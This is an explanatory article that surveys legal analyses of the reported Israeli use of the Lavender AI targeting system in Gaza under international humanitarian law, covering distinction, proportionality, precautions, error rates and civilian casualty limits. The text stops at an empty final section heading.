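# International humanitarian law analyses of Yuval Abraham's Lavender reporting

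## What did the Lavender report allege, and which rules of war does it engage?

Lavender is a computer system that the Israeli military uses to organize intelligence about people in the Gaza Strip. The public first learned of it on 3 April 2024, six months into the war that began when Hamas-led militants attacked southern Israel on 7 October 2023, killing about 1,200 people and abducting about 240. In *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call, Abraham (2024) reported that the army had used the system to mark tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants, with little human checking, and had systematically bombed such people in their family homes. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject much of that account. International lawyers have since asked whether the practices, if the report is right, were lawful under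 international humanitarian law (IHL), or the law of armed conflict, which governs how wars are fought.

### The officers' account

Abraham's main evidence is the testimony of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war and were directly involved in using AI to generate targets. Some of the figures come from four of the officers, some from two, and a few from only one, which matters when a legal argument relies on a single figure.

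In earlier wars, +972 Magazine reported, the Israeli army used the term "human target" only for senior operatives whom it was willing to kill at home among their families, and an officer had to assemble evidence on each one. After 7 October, the army applied the term to every member of Hamas's military wing, whatever their rank. Israeli intelligence had not routinely tracked the junior members, and its staff could not build tens of thousands of individual cases by hand, so the army turned to Lavender to find these members.

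According to the officers, the system learns from data on known members of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad (PIJ), a smaller armed group, and looks for the same characteristics in the rest of the population. It rates almost every one of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be a militant. Officers set a threshold, and anyone who scores above it becomes a potential target. The computer scientist Rainer Rehak, interviewed in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), identifies the technique as positive-unlabeled learning, meaning that the software starts from a small number of confirmed militants and scores everyone else by statistical similarity to them.

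Four of the six officers said the list held 37,000 people at its peak. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024), which drew on the same testimony, compares that number with pre-war US and Israeli estimates of 25,000 to 30,000 members in Hamas's military wing. The comparison is loose because the list also covered PIJ and kept changing. An officer whom Abraham calls B. said that on days without enough targets, the army attacked at a lower threshold. B. also said that when the army defined "Hamas operative" more broadly, the system began to bring up police officers and civil defense workers.

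The error rate comes from a check that intelligence staff made about two weeks into the war. They examined by hand a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked, and found that it had identified affiliation with Hamas correctly in 90 percent of cases. The army then approved sweeping use of the lists. According to B., everyone therefore knew in advance that about one in ten of the people marked did not belong to the military wing. If the rate held across the whole list, some 3,700 civilians would have been wrongly classified as lawful targets. But no officer gave that figure, and a sample drawn at one threshold is weak evidence of the error rate at another. It is also unclear what the checkers counted as correct. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom the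 source did not consider militants. If the checkers used an equally loose definition, the true share of civilians was higher than 10 percent.

According to the report, human review of the junior targets was minimal. The army did not require officers to ask why the system had marked someone or to look at the raw intelligence. B. reviewed dozens of targets a day, spending about 20 seconds on each, and checked only that the person was male, usually by listening to a voice. The reasoning was that Hamas and PIJ have no women in their military wings, so a woman's voice pointed to a mistake. The check could not detect when a male target was a civilian, and B. said the most common error arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man.

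Other software then linked each marked person to a house. One program, Where's Daddy?, alerted an officer when the person had entered the family home, and the officer marked the house for bombing. Three sources said that the army used only unguided bombs against junior militants, to save the expensive precision weapons, and that the unguided bombs usually collapsed the house on everyone inside. In some cases the bomb fell after the man had left, because nobody had checked in real time whether he was still there.

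The army had also set in advance how many civilians it would accept killing. Two officers said the limit was 15 or 20 civilians for a strike on a junior militant. B. recalled that it was 15 in the first week, then fell to five, then rose again. For a battalion or brigade commander, the army accepted more than 100 civilian deaths on several occasions. One source said it authorized about 300 in the strike of 17 October 2023 on Ayman Nofal, the commander of Hamas's Central Gaza Brigade.

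The officers' dates are not fully consistent. One officer, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two and stopped mainly to save munitions. But the approval to adopt Lavender's lists wholesale supposedly came about two weeks into the war, and another source placed the expansion to "tens of thousands" some weeks after that. The officers also did not say how many of the 37,000 the air force struck, though B. spoke of "thousands".

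### The military's reply

In its immediate published response to the Guardian, the IDF wrote that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack. It denied using any AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether a person is one. It said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition, and that commanders weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage for each one. It rejected outright the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

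In a longer statement on 18 June 2024, IDF (2024) describes a process in which an analyst identifies the target, an authorized intelligence officer approves it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. According to the statement, a person's presence in the database can never be the sole basis for treating them as a target. The statement also rules out assessing civilian harm by category, but the officers say the army did this when it set one limit for all junior militants.

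These replies mostly describe what IDF procedures require, while the officers described what people did in the operations rooms during a few weeks of 2023. Both accounts could be true if staff under pressure departed from the written procedure or if commanders temporarily relaxed it. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) is an early attempt to reconcile them. But the accounts conflict on whether any of the military's systems predicts who is a militant. The military denies this, whereas the officers say it is almost all Lavender does. On this point, +972 Magazine had evidence besides the testimony. In footage and slides from a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of the AI center in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a system that ranks people by their similarity to known militants and applies a threshold.

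The military has not answered the most specific allegations. It does not state in either document how long a review took, what error rate its own checks found, how many people the database held or how many civilian deaths it was prepared to accept. Nor does it mention the Where's Daddy? system. It last updated the June 2024 statement on 19 October 2026, and the statement still omits this information.

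### What later investigations added

In December 2024 The Washington Post published its own investigation, based on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. Three of those people confirmed that Lavender scores each person on how likely they are to belong to an armed group. They also named factors that raise the score, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or frequently changing address and phone number. Abraham had found similar examples only in a book by Unit 8200's commander, which does not mention Lavender by name.

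The Post reported more variation in human checking than Abraham did. Two of its sources said that before the war an analyst needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to validate a prediction from Lavender, and that the army cut this to one when the war began. A soldier said that in some cases poorly trained staff attacked people with no corroboration. Another person said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male, which closely matches B.'s account. But the Post also reported that vetting a recommendation could take from three minutes to five hours, a range that includes targets from Gospel, the system that suggests buildings and other objects. The figure of twenty seconds may therefore describe one officer's routine, or one phase of the war, better than the whole system.

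The Post added new details on how the army estimated civilian harm. For a campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza, one unit compared the number of phones connecting to a nearby cell tower with the number of people thought to live in the district. If the estimated occupancy was 25 percent or less, the software showed a green light and the building could go to a commander for decision. The soldier who described this method objected that it missed children without phones and anyone whose phone was off. The IDF told the Post that its tools had, if anything, reduced collateral damage and made a human-led process more accurate.

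Earlier the same week, a New York Times investigation, *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), had reported an order, issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, that let mid-ranking officers approve strikes endangering up to 20 people. The investigation drew on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, so it supports the figure of 20 with a much larger group of witnesses. The claim is slightly different, though, because a limit on what an officer may approve is not necessarily a standing allowance for every junior militant. According to a report in Country News on the investigation, the military acknowledged that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October but maintained that its forces had followed the law.

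Soldiers' accounts have continued to appear, most recently in *Naza*, a documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor that premiered in September 2026. Nearly all the witnesses are anonymous, so readers cannot tell how much the groups of sources overlap. Reporting by more than one newsroom now supports the claims about the scoring, the reduced checking in the first weeks and the figure of 20, but the 10 percent error rate and the 20-second review still trace back to the original testimony.

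### The three rules

The rules that these allegations engage appear in Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that codifies the main targeting rules.

The principle of distinction, stated in Article 48, allows a party to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives. Article 51 protects civilians from attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities, and Article 52 protects civilian objects such as homes unless they have become military objectives. Lavender's ratings bear on this rule most directly, because they sort people into those the army may attack and those it may not. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four of the military's digital tools, concluded that they rely on faulty data and inexact approximations, and singled out distinction as the rule at risk.

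The proportionality rule in Article 51(5)(b) forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Article 57 repeats the rule as an instruction to planners. Both sides of the comparison are forecasts, so an attack is judged by what the commander could reasonably expect beforehand, not by how many people died. The treaty sets no numerical limit. The limits of 15, 20 and 100 raise the question of whether anyone made the comparison for each particular strike.

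Article 57 governs precautions in attack and applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful, choose weapons and methods to avoid or at least minimize civilian harm, and call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not lawful. The short reviews, the unguided bombs, the preference for striking at home and the failure to confirm that the man was still there fall under this article.

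Israel has never joined the Protocol, but it is still bound by customary law, the rules that states follow in practice and accept as legally binding whether or not they have signed a treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) lists all three rules as custom in its 2005 study, and Israel's Supreme Court applied distinction and proportionality as custom in its 2006 judgment on targeted killings. Israel does not accept every article of the Protocol as custom, but its military does not contest these three rules. The military's June 2024 statement repeats part of Article 52's definition of a military objective almost word for word, and commits commanders to taking feasible precautions and assessing proportionality for each strike. The IDF and its critics therefore agree on the rules in general terms and disagree mainly about what happened.

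### A decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon

Much early commentary placed Lavender within the older debate about "killer robots", but nobody has reported that it selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention, which is how the ICRC defines autonomous weapons. States have discussed whether to ban or restrict such weapons since 2014, under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock, Rehak's co-author on a June 2026 paper about Lavender, explains in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* that it belongs to an earlier stage of the process and that its results feed into the planning of attacks that other forces carry out. An analysis published by the Lieber Institute at West Point also treats it as a decision-support system, meaning software that sorts information or recommends actions while a person formally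 makes the decision.

A treaty banning autonomous weapons might therefore not cover Lavender, but human involvement does not by itself make Lavender's use lawful. Article 57 puts its duties on the people who plan and decide on attacks, whatever tools they use, so an officer must verify a target whether it comes from a handwritten list or a database. How much thought the approval must involve is a separate dispute.

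All of these rules apply to each attack separately. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, an opinion essay for +972, objects that when an army produces targets by the thousand, examining each strike on its own reveals almost nothing about the overall result. He is criticizing how the law works as much as how Israel applied it. To rule on a particular strike, a court would still need the target's file, the intelligence besides the rating, the estimate of civilian casualties and the reason for the choice of weapon, and nobody outside the military has those records. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defense think tank, concedes that outsiders cannot fully gauge whether the reported claims are true without full access to the systems. Most legal authors therefore ask what would follow if the officers'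 description of the practices is accurate.

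## Can a person lawfully be targeted on the strength of a statistical rating?

A high rating from Lavender means that a person's contacts and recorded behavior resemble those of known militants. Under IHL, the person must actually belong to a group that an army may lawfully target, so resemblance is not a ground for attack. Whoever plans the strike must do everything feasible to verify membership beforehand. Lawyers disagree about who belongs to that group and how much a rating can help verify it.

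### Fighters, members and civilians

In the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024), Michael Schmitt, who teaches the law of armed conflict at West Point, lists the usual lawful human targets: combatants of a regular army, members of organized armed groups, and civilians taking a direct part in hostilities. If membership alone is enough, as many military lawyers hold, Israeli forces may attack a member of Hamas's military wing at any time, just as they could an enemy soldier. They may attack him even while he is asleep, unless he has surrendered or is out of action through wounds. Human Rights Watch, a critic of Lavender, also accepts that the laws of war do not prohibit attacks on military commanders at home, provided the attack meets the other rules.

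Lisa Wiese and Charlotte Langer take a much narrower view in Verfassungsblog's *Gaza, Artificial Intelligence, and Kill Lists* (2024). Combatant status exists only in international armed conflicts, which are essentially wars between states, and Israel does not regard Hamas as representing a state. Without that status, they argue, Article 51(3) of Additional Protocol I lets an army attack people only while they are actively engaged in hostilities, which it cannot assume of people sleeping at home. If they are right, even a perfectly accurate list of junior militants would not have justified bombing them as they slept. But their argument does not treat members of organized armed groups as a separate category. Without that category, a state's soldiers could lawfully be attacked at any time, while their opponents would regain protection whenever they stopped fighting.

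Israel's Supreme Court addressed this problem in its 2006 judgment on targeted killings. It classed militants as civilians, as Wiese and Langer do, but held that someone who joins an armed organization and commits a series of attacks remains a lawful target between those attacks. The court also required thoroughly verified information about the person's identity and activities before any strike.

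The ICRC's 2009 guidance on direct participation in hostilities treats a person as a member of an armed group, for targeting purposes, only if they have a "continuous combat function", meaning that their lasting role is to take a direct part in the fighting. A rocket crew member meets this test even between launches. A recruiter, a fundraiser or a political official normally does not, and keeps a civilian's protection except while taking a direct part in the fighting. The guidance is not binding, and some military lawyers find its test too narrow because it would normally protect an armed group's cook, although a cook in a state's army is a lawful target.

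The choice of test makes a large difference to the people on Lavender's lists. According to Abraham, the army entered "several thousand" people into its tracking programs in the first two weeks of the war. They included Hamas's Nukhba special forces and anti-tank operatives, who would easily qualify as lawful targets under the ICRC's test, and anyone who had entered Israel on 7 October, which could include people who belonged to no armed group. The army later added everyone Lavender had marked. One source asked whether a man counts as an operative if he draws no salary from Hamas but "helps them with all sorts of things", or if he used to belong and has left. Under the ICRC's test, neither man is a lawful target on those facts alone. Another source said Lavender had marked some minors, because being over 17 was not a condition.

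Article 50 of the Protocol requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about their status, but it does not specify how much doubt is enough. Schmitt describes the standard as reasonable grounds to believe that the target is lawful, which leaves room for honest mistakes. Human Rights Watch objects that a system like Lavender creates a presumption that people are military targets, when the law presumes that they are civilians. Scoring people creates such a presumption if the army treats everyone above the threshold as a militant until someone shows otherwise, but not if it uses the scores only to decide whom to investigate.

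### From a legal category to a man in a house

In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (2025), Wolf, a legal scholar at the University of Queensland, examines how an army could mistake a civilian for a fighter at each stage of the targeting process. Wolf uses the Lavender report as an illustration without vouching for its accuracy.

The process begins with legal qualification, when someone decides which class of people is a lawful target. In Gaza the class was reportedly every operative in the military wings of Hamas and PIJ, and Wolf thinks people probably made this decision without Lavender's help. Next, the army chooses a method for sorting individuals into the class, such as having analysts work by hand or with software. Wolf sees no inherent reason why the software should produce more false positives, meaning civilians wrongly classified as lawful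 targets. The army then chooses the features to sort by. The software classifies people by applying those features to its data, and an operator accepts or rejects each name. Finally, someone has to identify and locate the target, confirming that the man entering a house is the man on the list.

Wolf argues that the duty to verify covers all of these stages, since carelessness at any one can undo good work at the others. During the Kosovo war, for example, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because it mistook the embassy for a different building, not because anyone had decided that the embassy was a lawful target.

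Soldiers usually have to perform only one of the last two tasks. A patrol that meets an armed man has to decide whether he is an enemy fighter, but does not need his name. A team sent after a known commander has to be sure it has found the right person, but somebody has already determined his status. With Lavender and Where's Daddy? the army had to do both, and the errors compound. If, for illustration, the classification and the location were each right nine times in ten, only about 81 of every 100 strikes would find a real militant at home.

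The law requires only "feasible" checks, meaning those that are practicable or practically possible, taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account, so an army may consider the time and staff a further check would take and the targets it might miss as a result. For Wolf, the first precaution is to find out how often the system is wrong, because nobody can judge the value of a further check without that number. If two of every ten people marked are civilians, halving the error rate saves many lives and may justify a considerable delay, but the gain is much smaller if the figure is one in 100. Wolf adds that a method with an extremely high error rate, which the operators do not correct, may amount to an indiscriminate attack however burdensome it would be to improve.

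By this standard, the Israeli army reportedly took the right first step when it checked a sample of Lavender's results. According to the officers, it then took the result as a reason to stop checking individual cases, which is harder to defend. At the reported 10 percent error rate, a measure that halved the errors would have removed about 1,850 civilians from a list of 37,000.

### Proxy features and thresholds

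Wolf distinguishes features that can make someone a lawful target, such as carrying ammunition for an armed group, from proxy features that merely tend to accompany them, such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months. Proxy features cannot make a person targetable and are useful only so far as they correlate with membership in an armed group.

Armies have always relied on proxies to identify targets, so Human Rights Watch's criticism that Lavender's criteria come from an algorithm and have no basis in IHL goes too far as a general objection. A uniform, for example, is only evidence that a soldier belongs to the enemy's forces, and that membership makes him a lawful target. Wolf asks how strongly a proxy correlates with membership. For uniforms in a conventional war the correlation is nearly perfect, since armies issue them to tell soldiers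 from civilians, whereas people don't change phones to show that they are fighters.

The war probably weakened these correlations further. On 13 October 2023 the Israeli military ordered more than a million people to leave northern Gaza, and displaced families typically changed address often after that. One of Abraham's sources said that in war Palestinians "change phones all the time", and that they pass them to friends or wives or lose them. Other civilians came under suspicion because they were related to a militant, shared his name and nickname, or used a device that had once been his.

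Weak proxies can be useful in combination. Wolf imagines ten features and supposes that someone with all of them has a 90 percent chance of being a militant. For someone with nine, the chance might be 80 or 75 percent, depending on which is missing, and for someone with eight it might be 70 percent. Lavender's scale from 1 to 100 probably worked similarly, with a higher score for a closer match, but nobody outside the military knows how it combined the features or whether a score of 90 meant a 90 percent chance.

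The army then has to decide how closely a person must match the profile. In another of Wolf's examples, a person who matches it completely has a 99 percent probability of being a lawful target, but only half of the lawful targets match it completely. A commander who requires a full match will mark very few civilians but miss half the fighters. If the commander accepts people who show 90 percent of the features, the system will find more fighters but also mark more civilians.

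Some invented numbers show how quickly this can get worse. Suppose that an armed group has 30,000 members. A full match finds 15,000 of them, along with about 150 civilians. A looser threshold finds 27,000 members, along with 3,000 civilians. One in ten people on the longer list is a civilian, but among the people added by loosening the threshold, about 2,850 civilians and 12,000 militants, the share is nearly one in five. The average error rate therefore understates the risk to people just above the threshold, who are the ones an army adds when it runs out of targets.

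Missing half of the enemy's fighters is a real military disadvantage, and Wolf accepts that a commander may weigh it. But the army reportedly lowered the threshold because it was short of targets. One of Abraham's sources recalled adding about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped, and said that such decisions were not made at high levels. Neither account mentions anyone estimating how many more civilians the change would put at risk.

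### What the 10 percent means

The reported error rate of 10 percent must be the share of people on Lavender's list who were marked by mistake, or about 3,700 of the 37,000 listed at its peak. If Lavender had wrongly marked 10 percent of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, the list would have held some 230,000 civilians in addition to any militants.

The army's check supports this reading, because intelligence staff drew their sample of several hundred people from those Lavender had already marked. Such a check measures how reliable the list is, but not how many militants the system missed. Its result is also only an estimate. With a sample of 300, for example, the margin of error would be about 3.4 percentage points, so a list of 37,000 could include anywhere from about 2,400 to 5,000 civilians.

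Statisticians often define "false positive rate" differently, as the share of all civilians whom a system wrongly marks. For Lavender that would be about 0.16 percent, or 3,700 of Gaza's civilians. Both percentages describe the same 3,700 people, and a small percentage can mean a large number of mistakes. Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, makes this point about facial recognition, using the example of a system that wrongly matches 0.1 percent of 200,000 people. The article gives the result as 2,000 people, but the correct number is 200, which is still a lot if the army attacks them.

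The figure of 3,700 civilians on the list may well be too low. The training data reportedly included civil defense workers under the label "Hamas operative", so the software would have been trained to flag people who communicate like them. The staff who checked the sample may also have counted such people as correctly identified. If only 5 percent of the 33,300 supposedly correct cases were such people, the list would contain almost 5,400 civilians. Wiese and Langer think the choice of training labels may be legally decisive, because the engineers would in effect have trained the program to search for civilians.

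Another problem is that Lavender may have had few confirmed examples of civilians to learn from. Andersin quotes a 2021 assessment of that year's fighting in Gaza, according to which the Israeli military lacked data to train its algorithms on "what is not a target".

However, if some of the errors in the sample were women, the later check that a target was male would have removed them, leaving an error rate below 10 percent among the rest. Nobody has published a breakdown of the sample.

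The figure of 3,700 is an estimate of how many people the system wrongly marked, not how many were killed. Andersin writes that this many individuals "were unlawfully targeted", on the stated assumption that the army attacked everyone on the list, but no source has reported that it did. Some of those wrongly marked were presumably never attacked, and others may have survived. The estimate also leaves out the relatives and neighbors who died in strikes on correctly identified militants.

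None of the legal analysts names a probability at which a person becomes a lawful target, though Wolf raises the question. According to one of Abraham's sources, the army reasoned that even without being sure about an individual, "you know that statistically it's fine". But the rule on doubt applies to each person, and it would still apply if human intelligence analysts were wrong more than one time in ten, as a defender of the system could suggest. No one has published their error rate. An officer who knows only that a man is on the list knows there is roughly a one in ten chance he is a civilian, and often has the means to find out more. Even if 90 percent were enough when nothing further could be learned, an officer would still have to look at intelligence that was already available.

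### Whether such tools help to verify targets

Schmitt makes the best case for systems like Lavender. Targeting errors often happen because someone overlooked or misrouted a piece of intelligence. An army like Israel's collects far more intelligence than its analysts can read, and software that gathers everything known about a suspect makes them less likely to miss something important. It can also update information faster than people can and leave analysts more time to assess each case. Schmitt even thinks one could argue that failing to use such systems would sometimes violate the duty to take feasible precautions. If a search would find an army record showing that a suspect's phone now belongs to his brother, an officer who does not search has not done everything feasible.

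This is persuasive for the kind of system that Schmitt describes. Following the Israeli military's account of Lavender as a database, he assumes that it does not identify anyone as a member of an armed group. He says that he has no first-hand knowledge of how the army uses it, and that its benefits depend on how reliable its output is. His analysis appeared in June 2024, six months before three sources confirmed to The Washington Post that Lavender scores people on how likely they are to belong to an armed group. According to the officers, Lavender supplied the suspects and nobody had to look at the evidence for junior militants, whereas an analyst who consults a database already has a suspect and is looking for evidence.

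Human Rights Watch considers positive-unlabeled learning inadequate for identifying lawful targets, because the data are probably biased and incomplete and outsiders cannot examine how the algorithm reaches its results. It also worries about how the labels are defined, noting that in the West Bank the Israeli military has banned Palestinian human rights organizations as terrorist groups. It is more cautious about the law, concluding that Israeli forces would be violating the laws of war if they acted on the ratings "without sufficient scrutiny or any additional information" and civilians were harmed as a result. This implies that a rating might lawfully form part of a properly investigated case.

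Andersin reaches a similar position by analyzing facial recognition, which the Israeli military has used in Gaza and which may or may not feed into Lavender. The technology can help establish who a man is, but not whether he is a lawful target. That depends on what he does and in what circumstances, and a person must make that legal assessment. Software can find correlations between people's behavior, but not the reasons for it. She still thinks that facial recognition can improve verification, and that commanders who have it may arguably be obliged to use it. But she cautions that false matches become more likely in crowded places with poor light. An Israeli official told The New York Times that the system had at times wrongly flagged civilians as wanted Hamas militants.

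Schmitt and Andersin both accept that software can contribute to verification and that people remain responsible for the result. They disagree more about what the Israeli military did than about what the law allows.

### The male-only check and the delayed strike

If the officers' account is right, even Schmitt's argument does not justify how the army handled junior targets. He expects analysts to have better information and more time to consider it. But B. said he only confirmed that the target was a man, and the army used the time saved to approve more targets. Schmitt calls reports that analysts accepted the output without further assessment "especially troubling".

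In Wolf's terms, being male is an additional feature that a human operator applies after the software has finished. Such a feature is a useful precaution if it removes false positives. This one could remove women whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but not men who had merely received a militant's phone, which B. called the most common error. About half of Gaza's population would pass the test. In a later and more critical Lieber Institute article, *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, Andersin concludes that such a check cannot satisfy the principle of distinction "under any circumstances". That is right if there was no other check. If an analyst had already confirmed the man's membership from other intelligence, as the military says its procedures require, listening for a male voice would be a harmless extra step.

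The delay before some strikes could make an attack unlawful even when Lavender was right. Wiese and Langer note that a substantial time reportedly sometimes passed between a Where's Daddy? alert and the bombing, so the man could have left. Wolf asks how often such software wrongly reports that someone has come home, but even a correct alert can be out of date an hour later. Human Rights Watch adds that phone location data are not accurate enough to show that a specific person is in a specific place, and that in a war zone a phone's location is a poor indication of where its owner is. Schmitt's point about fresher information does not solve this problem, because information about a man's whereabouts is useful only if someone checks it again before the strike.

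Abraham reports that the army made this check in earlier wars, when an officer had to know in real time that the target was at home before the army could approve a strike on him there. At that time, the list held a few dozen senior commanders. The army could argue that the same care was not feasible for tens of thousands of junior militants, but the army itself had decided to put them on the list.

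## Were the reported limits on civilian deaths and the strikes on homes lawful?

A strike on a genuine militant at home can still be unlawful because of the other people in the house. It may be disproportionate, and even a proportionate strike breaches Article 57 if a different time, place or weapon could feasibly have reduced the harm.

### How a commander weighs civilian deaths

Courts judge a commander's proportionality assessment by what a reasonable person in the same position would have expected from the information available before the attack. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied this test in 2003, when it convicted General Stanislav Galić over the siege of Sarajevo. Honest commanders could disagree about a close case because civilian lives and military advantage can't be measured in a common unit, but some results would be unacceptable to any reasonable commander.

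In its 2006 judgment on targeted killings, Israel's Supreme Court described a clear case at each extreme. Soldiers may shoot a sniper who is firing from his porch, even if they hit an innocent neighbor, but they may not bomb the building from the air if that would harm scores of residents and passers-by. The strikes that officers described to Abraham are closer to the bombing, because the targeted men were at home with their families and were not firing at anyone.

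In 2002, the Israeli air force dropped a one-ton bomb on the Gaza City house of Salah Shehadeh, who led Hamas's military wing, killing him and more than a dozen civilians. An Israeli commission of inquiry found in 2011 that the civilian harm had been disproportionate, but that the planners had not foreseen it because their intelligence was faulty. Under a limit of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant, planners would accept a similar toll in advance for a far less important target.

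The attacker must also assess the weight of the anticipated advantage, according to the Lieber Institute's *An Operational Perspective of Military Advantage and Proportionality*. Olivia Flasch, a lawyer who has advised the UN on such questions, gave an example in The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025). If a commander is 80 percent sure that the target is the mastermind of a terrorist organization, and the target's death would probably end the war, the advantage is high. She said this assessment did not apply to rank-and-file fighters.

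An army could argue that killing each junior militant helps destroy Hamas. When the United Kingdom and several other states ratified Additional Protocol I, they declared that they would assess the military advantage of an attack as a whole rather than part by part. That makes sense for a coordinated operation, such as bombing several bridges to cut one supply route, but it is much harder to apply to months of separate air strikes. An army that counted the combined advantage of all those strikes would also have to count the civilian deaths from all of them.

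### A quota or a limit on authority

IHL does not forbid an army to set a numerical limit on civilian deaths. Ben Saul, the UN special rapporteur on human rights and counterterrorism, objects to how high the reported limit was. In a post quoted by Dawn, he wrote that if the army had allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for every junior operative, many Israeli strikes would be war crimes.

Noah Sylvia, writing for RUSI, is more concerned with how commanders used the limit on civilian deaths. Sylvia doubts that a military lawyer rigorously examined every strike when there were so many, and suggests that legal advice may have been only a yes or no on whether the predicted deaths were within the acceptable rate. In that case, the limit would have worked as a standing allowance, and nobody would have asked whether the deaths expected from a particular strike were excessive relative to the military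 advantage of killing that target. Even three deaths can be excessive if the target has little military importance.

Defenders of the Israeli military say such numbers limit who may approve a strike. According to The Cipher Brief's *Correcting the Record on the IDF and Lethal Targeting*, a strike that exceeds the threshold goes to a more senior and experienced commander, while one below it still needs a proportionality assessment.

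The US military had a similar rule, the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. Adams (2017) defines it as the maximum number of possible civilian casualties a decision-maker could approve before the decision moved to the highest levels of government. Lawfare traces it to the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States and its allies wanted limits that commanders could apply under the stress of battle. Defense Daily reported that the Pentagon removed the value from its doctrine in 2018. Sylvia accepts it as a precedent for the Israeli limits, but notes that Western militaries tolerated far fewer civilian deaths.

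Later reporting suggests that the order of 7 October 2023 limited officers' authority, at least on paper. Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*, a summary of the New York Times investigation, says mid-ranking officers had the authority to risk up to 20 civilians. On a few occasions the high command approved strikes that it knew would endanger as many as 100, which fits a system in which the most dangerous strikes need higher approval. In April 2024 an IDF spokesman, quoted by The Washington Times (2024), had denied that any Hamas member was "automatically approved" for attack with 15 to 20 expected casualties. He had also denied that the army targeted anyone with 100 expected civilian casualties, but that second denial is hard to reconcile with the later findings.

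How officers used this authority is less clear. Reuters reported that from November 2023 the military halved the number of civilians it would risk in attacks on low-level targets. The limit seems to have depended on the kind of target as well as who approved the strike, as Abraham's sources said. JTA's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7*, another account of the Times investigation, adds that the army struck targets on less intelligence than in earlier conflicts, although some commanders tried hard to maintain standards. Neither account establishes whether officers made a separate judgment when the expected deaths were below the limit. The order probably left that judgment to them, but many had little time or information to make it properly.

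Even if the number only limited what officers could approve, staying within it would not make a strike lawful. Fifteen expected civilian deaths might be acceptable if a junior militant were about to fire a rocket into a crowded town, but it is hard to see how they could be routinely acceptable for men asleep at home. The IDF denies that it had such a routine allowance, and it has not argued in its published replies that one would be lawful.

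### Striking the family home

Under Article 57, the army also had to consider whether it could kill the same man with fewer civilian deaths. Suppose a night strike would kill three members of his family, but the army could wait until he left the house alone in the morning. Even if the night strike were proportionate, it would be unlawful if waiting brought no real military disadvantage.

One officer told Abraham that the army bombed militants in their homes "as a first option", as quoted in International Business Times' *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*. The officer explained, "It's much easier to bomb a family's home." An army may take difficulty into account, but a harder alternative can still be feasible. According to Reuters, before the October order the military could target rank-and-file militants only when they were alone outside. It must therefore have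 thought such strikes practicable against at least some of them.

Whether it was practicable to wait until a target was away from home depends on how many targets there were and how urgent each strike was. Sylvia points out that Gaza's militants have no real air defenses and that Israeli aircraft can watch the territory almost constantly, so the army could probably follow one man until he was away from his family. It might not have had enough drones and analysts to follow thousands at once. A crowded street or shelter could also hold more civilians than a man's home, and a man who spent his days in a tunnel might be within reach only at night. But the army could usually have delayed a strike on a junior militant who was not about to fight.

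In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF says that unguided bombs are standard in developed militaries, that its aircraft calculate a precise release point for them, and that the clear majority of the munitions it uses are guided. In December 2023, however, Just Security's *Unhuman Killings* cited a US intelligence assessment that nearly half of the munitions dropped on Gaza had been unguided. Outsiders do not know how many guided bombs the army had. Saving them can be a legitimate reason for using unguided ones if stocks are low and another front may open, but the argument is much weaker if the army had plenty and simply considered junior militants not worth the expense.

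But a guided bomb might not have saved the family. Guidance makes a bomb more likely to hit the right house, which protects the neighbors, but a bomb large enough to collapse the house will kill the people inside whether or not it is guided. Sylvia makes a similar point about the 2,000-pound bombs that Israel has fitted with guidance kits. A smaller warhead might have limited the damage to one room or floor, but with a larger one, the time and place of the strike mattered more than guidance.

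Sylvia also mentions raids with small arms, which could spare most of a household but would put soldiers at much greater risk. Sending troops to thousands of houses was not realistic before the ground invasion began in late October 2023. Another possible precaution is a warning, which Article 57 requires unless circumstances do not permit, but a warning also lets the target escape. JTA describes a senior Islamic Jihad commander who survived an attempt on his life in 2014 because the army had warned civilians. In 2023 the army struck without warning, killing him and 20 members of his extended family.

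Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett, law professors at Utrecht and Belfast, argue in the Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026) that states increasingly begin with proportionality and accept a certain level of civilian harm, when they should first take the slower steps that would reduce it. If a strike is expected to kill 12 civilians and the limit is 20, an officer may never consider whether it could be carried out without killing any.

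### What the software contributed

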